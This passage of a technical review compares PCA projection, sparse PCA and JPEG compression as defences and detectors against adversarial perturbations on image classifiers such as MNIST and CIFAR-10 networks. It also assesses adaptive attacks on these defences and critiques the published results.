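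To test whether projection could make a CNN even more robust, Carlini and Wagner turned the k coefficients back into full-sized images and trained a CNN on them. Its accuracy was 99% with at least 25 dimensions, but it was no more robust than a CNN trained on the original images.

That result makes the explanation of Bhagoji and colleagues less convincing. Rebuilt images keep the arrangement of pixels, and an accuracy of 99% means that they also keep nearly all the information the network uses. A simpler possibility is that CNNs depend less on the fragile low-variance components, so removing them helps little. Neither paper tests this directly, but it would fit the digit results, where projection multiplied the necessary perturbation by about six for the linear SVM and by two or three for the fully connected networks, but left it about the same for CNNs.

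### A disagreement about the baseline

The two groups largely agree on what projection does. Bhagoji and colleagues measured how much it improves a given classifier, and Carlini and Wagner confirmed the improvement for the small network. But Carlini and Wagner also found that the small network with projection is less secure than the best simple alternative, an ordinary CNN.

The appropriate comparison depends on what the defender can change. Projection gives real protection to someone who has to use a linear SVM, perhaps because its weights are easy to interpret, but not to someone who wants the most robust image classifier and can start with a stronger model. The second situation is more common in image recognition, so Carlini and Wagner's comparison is more useful there. It is less relevant to the sensor data, for which they tested no alternative.

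Projection is linear and both groups computed exact gradients through it, so gradient masking is not an issue in this dispute. For the SVM, the attack finds the nearest point at which the label changes, so no better L2 attack can lower the reported robustness. Requiring pixel values to stay between 0 and 1 could only make the attack harder. For the networks, a stronger attack might lower the reported robustness somewhat, but there is no sign of the sudden collapse that followed better attacks on JPEG.

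### Choosing the retained dimension

Al-Najjar and Megyeri, in *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks*, a 2022 conference paper, looked more closely at how the choice of k affects robustness. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothes in the same 28 by 28 format. They set k by the share of variance to be kept:

| Variance kept | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
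|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k for digits | 16 | 23 | 34 | 53 | 103 | 281 | 458 |
| k for clothes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 65 | 319 | 619 |

Al-Najjar and Megyeri needed 281 components to retain 99% of the variance in digit images, while Bhagoji and colleagues needed 331. The difference probably arises because Al-Najjar and Megyeri did not subtract the average image first, since they describe no such step. Without it, the first component would account for a large share of the total variance.

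Their classifiers were fully connected networks with zero, one, two or four hidden layers. They compared PCA with two other ways of reducing an image to k numbers: a random projection and a linear layer that the network learned during training. Any narrow layer limits the information available to the classifier, so if that alone provided robustness, all three should do about equally well.

Under normal training, the PCA networks were more robust than both controls against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations. The attacker ran 100 steps of PGD through the projection from ten random starting points, with budgets of 10 for L1 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes), 1 for L2 and 0.1 for L∞. On clean images, the learned layer was more accurate when k was small, but the difference shrank as the networks gained hidden layers.

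The result supports the weight argument of Bhagoji and colleagues, since the learned layer could have ignored the low-variance components but apparently did not.

Robustness peaked at an intermediate number of components, k, most clearly for the images of clothes. With too few components, the classifier loses information it needs, and with too many, its input again includes directions that are easy to attack. Carlini and Wagner found a peak at 25 dimensions, which is consistent with this. Al-Najjar and Megyeri found that 25 dimensions keep only slightly more than 80% of the variance in the images of digits, far less than the usual 99%.

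Al-Najjar and Megyeri also tried rebuilding the image and described the rebuilt version as suitable for CNNs, but did not test it on one. They therefore do not answer Carlini and Wagner's objection, and they cite neither of the two 2017 papers.

### Sparse components

An ordinary principal component usually gives some weight to almost every pixel. Sparse PCA searches for components that use only a few pixels each but still capture much of the variance. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compared the two methods in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. For the digits, they kept about 5% of the weights in each sparse component.

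Their theory covers a linear classifier on top of the projection. Let the rows of W be the components, let u hold the classifier's weights on the coefficients, and let m be the margin, the amount by which the score favours the correct class. The label cannot change if the budget is smaller than:

m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁ for an L∞ budget

m / ‖Wᵀu‖₂ for an L2 budget

The vector Wᵀu gives the classifier's effective weight on each pixel. The subscript 1 means adding up the absolute values of its entries.

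Sparsity can help against an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε because it limits how far the attacker can move a component's coefficient. For a component of length 1, the attacker can move the coefficient by 28ε if the component weights all 784 pixels equally, but by at most about 6.2ε if it uses only 39 pixels, about 5% of them.

Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity also helps with L2 budgets, but their reasoning is weaker there. Each component is defined to have length 1, so an L2 budget of ε can move its coefficient by ε whether or not the component is sparse. Any advantage has to come from how the components combine and from what the classifier learns. They acknowledge that their theory also assumes the margin doesn't shrink when the components become sparse.

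In the experiments, each projection kept 100 to 200 components and was followed by a fully connected network with two hidden layers. On MNIST, under FGSM with an L∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was close to random guessing with ordinary PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. The gap was wider for PGD with 40 steps and for a related attack that adds momentum to the steps. On MNIST with L2 budgets, the two methods differed only for larger perturbations.

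The researchers also used a two-class task from CIFAR-10, aeroplanes against frogs, after converting the colour photographs to greyscale. Sparse PCA again did better, though only slightly against an attack that changes random squares and uses no gradients.

Sparse PCA therefore seems better than ordinary PCA for this kind of network, particularly against L∞ attacks. But the comparison includes no CNN and no classifier without a projection, so it gives no reason to think sparse PCA would beat the undefended CNN in Carlini and Wagner's test.

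### PCA combined with adversarial training

Adversarial training generates adversarial images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Bhagoji and colleagues suggested combining it with PCA but left this to later work. Adversarial training alone had done very little to protect their linear SVMs.

Al-Najjar and Megyeri combined PCA with adversarial training, using L∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. Adding PCA improved robustness to L1 and L2 attacks, which the training had not included, but made little difference to accuracy on clean images or under L∞ attacks.

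In *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) found that PCA significantly lowered both the clean and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on images of digits and clothes. They used a network whose workings are easier to analyse because a purely linear part decides which units to switch on. They built PCA into the input layer for training and testing, widened the other layers to make up for the lost dimensions, and attacked the whole system with 40 steps of PGD. They plot the size of the drop in accuracy at several values of k.

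Their training used a budget of 0.3, three times that of Al-Najjar and Megyeri. Even without PCA, adversarial training gave the fully connected network an accuracy of only 66.4% on clean digits and 49.8% under attack, while normal training gave 97.7% and 1.6%. A convolutional version reached 97.5% and 78.9% with adversarial training. PCA may therefore have removed information that the fully connected networks needed, and a more capable network might lose less accuracy.

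Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between the aims of PCA and adversarial training. They argue that PCA chooses a subspace as close as possible to the data, while adversarial training moves the boundaries at which units switch on or off further from the data. But an image can lie close to the PCA subspace and still be far from every switching boundary, so the two aims need not conflict.

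The weight argument explains both studies more plausibly. Unlike normal training, adversarial training penalises reliance on components that are easy to change, at least for the kind of perturbation used in training. The network can then learn which components to ignore, and a fixed projection only restricts which components it can use. This would explain why Al-Najjar and Megyeri found no benefit for L∞ attacks but some for L1 and L2. The explanation remains a hypothesis because neither study measured how much weight the trained networks gave to low-variance components.

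### From digits to colour photographs

All five studies of projection with retrained classifiers used adaptive attacks, so their evidence is better in that respect than many of the early JPEG results. None of the five used colour images.

| Study | Data | Classifiers with PCA | Adaptive attack | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues | digits, phone sensors | linear, fully connected, CNN | yes | no |
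| Carlini and Wagner | digits | fully connected, CNN | yes | no |
| Al-Najjar and Megyeri | digits, clothes | linear, fully connected | yes | no |
| Steunou and colleagues | digits, greyscale CIFAR-10 | fully connected | yes | no |
| Rao and colleagues | digits, clothes | fully connected, gated | yes | no |

MNIST suits PCA unusually well, because the digits are centred and 25 components are enough for 97% accuracy. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) argues that image recognition in general needs detailed information about content, which a large reduction in dimension would damage. It recommends such reductions for the simpler task of deciding whether an image belongs to a single known class.

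Shaham and colleagues' tests on colour photographs are consistent with this argument, although they fitted PCA to each image separately and did not retrain the network. PCA reduced clean accuracy less on Inception v4 than on v3, but the row-based version still lowered it from 96.7% to 85.3% on v4, and the patch-based version to 81.1%. Neither version did well on v4 against perturbations made for v3. Shaham and colleagues also ran two white-box attacks on all their filters, and they singled out JPEG as doing well. Retraining on a PCA basis fitted to the whole collection might preserve more accuracy, but these results are not encouraging.

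Even a similar relative gain would help less on photographs. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the average perturbation needed to fool an undefended network had an L2 size of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over all the values in an image, that is about 19 levels per pixel for a digit but only 0.8 levels per colour value for a small photograph. Tripling the perturbation would change each pixel of the digit by about 56 levels, which anyone would notice, but each colour value of the photograph by only 2.3 levels, which is still practically invisible. Carlini and Wagner therefore warn against evaluating defences on MNIST alone.

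Researchers who use PCA on colour images have mostly combined it with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. They can then prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the result. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but makes the image harder to classify. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) adds a projection layer to the network to ease this conflict, noting that CIFAR-10 images lose little when reduced to 200 dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so projecting onto 200 components shrinks random noise to about a quarter of its length. Here PCA mainly filters out the defender's own noise, and the guarantee against an attacker comes from the smoothing.

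*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) applies a similar combination to CIFAR-10 and to photographs of house numbers. Its projection fully protects against perturbations that lie entirely within the discarded components, which the experiments show can fool undefended networks. But an adaptive attacker has no reason to stay within those components, so protection against other perturbations again depends on the smoothing.

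## Whether adversarial perturbations lie in what the filters discard

JPEG compression and PCA projection both depend on adversarial perturbations lying mainly in the part of an image that the filter removes. Attacks may only tend to produce such perturbations when nothing constrains them, or successful perturbations may have to lie there because no small change to the retained part can fool the classifier. A tendency is enough to explain why the filters work against attackers who are unaware of them, but it would not stop an adaptive attacker, who could put the perturbation in the part the filter keeps.

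### The last principal components

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, reported that adversarial images have unusual coefficients along the components with the least variance. They fitted PCA to the training images and whitened the coefficients of each test image. Their detector computes the variance of the whitened coefficients from a fixed position onwards, and a high variance suggests an adversarial image. For digits, they used the coefficients from the 700th of 784 onwards, and for CIFAR-10, from the 2,500th of 3,072.

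The researchers tested the detector on FGSM with a step of 10/255 and on an iterated attack with steps of 1/255. Both attacks targeted a randomly chosen label, and the researchers kept only images to which the network gave that label with a probability above 50%. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which an adversarial image scored higher than a clean one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Images | FGSM | Iterated attack |
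|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 92.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100 | 92.4 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector by adding a penalty to the attack that kept the variance within one standard deviation of the clean average. The attack then produced no adversarial digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. If no better search could succeed, this would be evidence that adversarial perturbations must use the last components.

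Carlini and Wagner repeated the digit experiment with their L2 attack and found the same difference in the last components, but traced it to the blank borders of the images. Border pixels are almost always exactly zero in MNIST, so the components concentrated on them have almost no variance. The last 74 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the total variance, and all 74 are among the 85 that the detector uses for digits.

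Whitening divides the coefficients of these components by numbers very close to zero, so even a faint grey in a corner produces an enormous coefficient. This probably explains why the original paper found every FGSM digit to be more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. For digits, the detector mostly measures whether the border is perfectly black, so an attacker can evade it by leaving the border unchanged.

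CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images in that dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel did find a difference, possibly because their perturbations were larger. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 10/255 gives an L2 size of about 2.2, roughly 13 times the average that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed against an undefended network.

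The CIFAR-10 result for FGSM is also weaker evidence about where perturbations lie than it seems. If a perturbation has the same size along all 3,072 components, the last 573 contain only their proportional share of its squared length, about 19%. But natural images vary so little along these components that the perturbation still stands out. Random noise of the same size would probably trigger the detector too. So an image can have abnormal coefficients along the last components even when most of the perturbation lies in the others.

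Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector by letting the attack change only the first k components. The detector examines only the later coefficients, which then stay exactly as they were in the clean image. The earlier search had therefore failed to find adversarial images that do exist. One likely reason is that its penalty became infinite at the edges of a narrow range, and small changes to a digit could move the variance far outside that range.

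They also tested a detector by Li and Li that applies PCA inside the network, to the outputs of its convolutional layers. An image must pass one check per layer. Li and Li had reported that, against an older attack on ImageNet, the first check caught 80% of adversarial images with no false alarms. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which did not try to evade the detector, the first check caught 62% of adversarial digits and wrongly flagged 37% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it caught 56% and wrongly flagged 40%. With all the checks in place, the detector rejected 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

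### Removing components until the label changes

In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) fitted a separate PCA to the rows of each image, much as Shaham and colleagues did in their row-based filter. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 rows of 672 values and so up to 224 components. Jere and colleagues removed components one at a time, starting with the one with the least variance, and classified the rebuilt image after each removal.

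The (k,p) point marks when the label changes. k is roughly the number of components the image needs to keep its original label, and p is the probability the network gives that label at that point. For a successful adversarial image, the original label is the wrong one.

Jere and colleagues tested three attacks on three ImageNet networks: DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and JSMA, which changes a few pixels one at a time. For each of the nine combinations, they collected 100 adversarial images and 128 clean ones, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart by their (k,p) points. It was correct 94.81% of the time on the combination it was trained on and 93.36% on average across different networks and attacks. The attacks were designed to fool only the networks, not the detector.

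Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, repeated the test with more attacks and called the earlier results "highly optimistic". They also turned the detector into a defence that removes components from any image the detector flags as adversarial until the label changes, then returns the new label. They used 500 ImageNet images and a ResNet-18. The table gives their results as percentages, with logistic regression as the detector.

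| Attack | Setting ε | Clean and adversarial images told apart | Correct label restored | Second-highest logit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | – | 99.0 | 100 | 96.4 |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 83.5 | 46.8 | 8.8 |
| DeepFool | 0.1 | 84.5 | 41.9 | 6.6 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 79.5 | 55.5 | 10.2 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 58.5 | 37.6 | 0.6 |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 69.5 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 64.0 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
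| FGSM | 0.5 | 81.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The last column, a comparison that uses no PCA, shows how often the class with the second-highest logit was the correct one. For the Carlini-Wagner attack this was nearly always true, because the attack had raised a wrong class just above the correct one and stopped. Gupte and colleagues give this as the likely reason for their defence's success. FGSM changes many logits at once, so the next label to appear is often wrong too.

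The (k,p) point therefore seems to measure mainly how close an image is to a class boundary. Removing a few components undoes a minimal perturbation for the same reason that JPEG compression does. For the other attacks, removing components restored the correct label far more often than choosing the class with the second-highest logit did, but this does not establish that the perturbations lay along the removed components.

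The restoration rates are also calculated as if the system had recognised every adversarial image. Otherwise the Carlini-Wagner rate could not be 100%, because the detector makes some errors. A false alarm on a correctly labelled clean image always replaces the correct label with a wrong one. The published tables do not include accuracy on clean images, so the overall benefit is unknown. Gupte and colleagues suspected that an attacker who knew about the defence could get around it, but they did not test this.

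### Attacks that use only the retained directions

We can test directly whether perturbations must lie in the discarded part by preventing an attack from using it. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) did this for ImageNet photographs in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. They applied the DCT to the whole picture instead of to 8 by 8 blocks, and let the Carlini-Wagner attack change only the most slowly varying patterns. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical (root-mean-square) changes per colour value.

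| Share of patterns allowed | Number of patterns | Attack success, % | Typical change, levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 150,528 | 100 | 1.3 |
| 1/64 | 2,352 | 100 | 2.1 |
| 1/256 | 588 | 95.5 | 3.2 |
| 1/1,024 | 147 | 56.0 | 3.2 |

When the attack could use only one in every 64 patterns, it still succeeded on every image, and the perturbation was only 1.6 times as large. If the network had been equally sensitive to all patterns, a linear estimate would make the perturbation 8 times as large, the square root of 64. The network must therefore be much more sensitive to slow patterns than to the average pattern.

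JPEG also preserves these patterns well. The fastest of the 2,352 patterns completes a cycle in 16 pixels, the same as the JPEG pattern with u = 1, and JPEG uses some of its smallest quantisation steps for patterns this slow. A linear filter that leaves the slow patterns unchanged would let the whole perturbation through.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger also attacked a network with JPEG at quality 75 in front of it. Their attacker could only submit images and see whether the system still gave the original label. They used the boundary attack, which starts from an image the system already misclassifies. It adds random noise, moves the result slightly closer to the original picture, and keeps the change if the system is still wrong. With ordinary noise, the attack made no progress against JPEG. With noise made only of slowly varying patterns, it reduced the average perturbation to about 8 levels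 per value after 30,000 attempts.

This attacker did not need to know which filter was present, because the system's answers reflected the filter's effect. Even without a defence, the restriction cut the median number of queries needed to reach a perturbation of that size from 4,020 to 1,128. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), another query-based attack, uses the same kind of restriction, taking all its noise from the lowest-frequency 6.25% of DCT patterns.

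Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that restricting a gradient attack to low-frequency patterns made it less effective against an undefended network when the attacker had full access. The restriction also didn't help perturbations transfer from one normally trained network to another. It did help against adversarially trained networks, and they suggest that adversarial training had left weaknesses at low frequencies. An attacker facing an undefended network thus has little reason to avoid the patterns that a filter would discard, even though it could.

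The filtered gradient attack of Shaham and colleagues is also meant to stay within the retained patterns, but their implementation only partly does so. It filters the gradient and then takes the sign of each entry, as FGSM does. Taking the sign turns a smooth wave into a square wave, which also contains higher frequencies. For a single cosine wave, 81% of the squared length stays at the original frequency, and the filter may remove the rest.

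Of the filters tested, JPEG preserved the most accuracy under this attack and under BPDA. But both attacks took only one step, so the comparison is weak evidence that JPEG is secure.

### The frequencies that classifiers use

High-frequency detail contains information about an image's class, so a filter that removes it also removes information that classifiers can use. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% when only low frequencies were left, although the pictures looked like blobs of colour. It reached 50% when only high frequencies were left, although people could barely see anything in the pictures.

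Yin and colleagues also tested how sensitive networks are to each frequency by adding a single wave pattern of fixed size to the test images. A normally trained network made many errors at every frequency except the very lowest. On ImageNet, some of these patterns reduced accuracy to below 30%, and finding them required no gradient computation. They concluded that errors are easy to find at low frequencies, so JPEG should not be expected to withstand a worst-case attack.

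Their measurements of PGD perturbations also help explain why the filters work against attackers who are unaware of them. On a normally trained network, the perturbations were spread roughly evenly over all frequencies, much as Liu and colleagues found for FGSM. Natural images are concentrated at low frequencies, so an even spread looks like an excess of high frequencies by comparison. A filter that keeps only a small share of the patterns will discard most of such a perturbation, as it would most random noise.

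On an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, as natural images are. The frequencies of a perturbation therefore depend on the classifier as well as the attack. A filter that removes fine detail removes little of these perturbations, which may be another reason compression did not help the 11 robust classifiers that Räber and colleagues tested.

The evidence suggests that unconstrained attacks on normally trained networks tend to put much of the perturbation in what the filters discard, but perturbations can succeed without lying there. Confining an attack to the retained directions can require a larger perturbation, though the increase varies widely. In Carlini and Wagner's digit tests, a convolutional network required no increase, while a small fully connected one required nearly three times the perturbation.

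### Whether compression makes correct labels less stable

In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, published in April 2026, Evans, Jandu and colleagues argue that compression can make a classifier easier to fool. They propose that compression shrinks the region around an image in which the classifier gives the correct label, so a smaller perturbation would be enough to change the label.

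To measure the region, they took 100 correctly classified images and examined a plane in pixel space through each. One axis followed the gradient of the loss, and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. They sampled a 61-by-61 grid of points on each plane, going up to 0.35 in L2 norm along each axis. They then compressed the image at every point with JPEG, at qualities from 95 down to 10, and classified the results. As quality fell, fewer points received the correct label, and the average margin by which the correct class led the others shrank.

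Some of this shrinkage probably comes from the usual loss of accuracy on compressed images. In the same study, JPEG at quality 25 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 80.1% to 66.3%. If compression makes the network misclassify the original picture, it is likely to misclassify most of the points around that picture too.

The paper's mathematical argument does not establish the shrinkage either. It bounds how fast the network's output can change as the image changes, and from this derives a maximum distance to the class boundary, but such a bound gives a minimum distance. JPEG's output also jumps at its rounding boundaries, where no such bound exists.

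Evans and colleagues compressed each image before the attacker altered it. The table gives ResNet-18's percentage accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Budget | Original image attacked | JPEG image attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1 | 38.2 |
| 0.04 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| 0.06 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.08 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Compressing the image first lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points. The gap narrows as the budget grows, although the paper describes it as widening. The text also reports a much larger effect, a fall from 23.4% to 8.5% at a budget of 0.03, but the main results table gives 10.0% instead of 23.4%.

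The ImageNet results are also hard to interpret because the paper describes the attack settings inconsistently. PGD reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 9.7% on original images and 1.0% on compressed ones. The paper says that the budgets were the same, but its default settings list a PGD budget of 2/255 with five steps for original images, and about 5/255 with ten steps for compressed ones.

The tests on six adversarially trained networks are more informative because they used a stated perturbation budget of 8/255. Under PGD, accuracy was 4.5 to 8.2 points lower on images that had been JPEG-compressed before the attack. But the paper does not give these networks' accuracy on compressed images without an attack, so some of the difference may again be ordinary compression damage.

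These findings are consistent with the gains against unaware attackers. Evans and colleagues also found such gains when they compressed images after the attack instead of before it. Compression raised ResNet-18's accuracy on FGSM-attacked images from 23.4% to 45.9%. They explain that compression can remove the parts of a perturbation that pushed the image over the decision boundary, even though it moves clean images closer to that boundary.

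Their two kinds of measurement also start from different images. The classifier already gives the correct label to most points near a correctly classified picture, so compression cannot improve those labels and may make some of them wrong. An unaware attack produces misclassified images, so compression may correct their labels but cannot lower accuracy.

JPEG compression can correct the classification of an attacked image while also reducing the lead that an adaptive attacker must overcome. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 on a clean image, and a perturbation reduces that lead by 12, so the classifier is wrong. If JPEG lowers the clean lead to 7 but cuts the perturbation's effect to 4, the correct class leads by 3 and the classifier is right again. However, an adaptive attacker whose perturbation survives compression needs to overcome a lead of 7 instead of 10.
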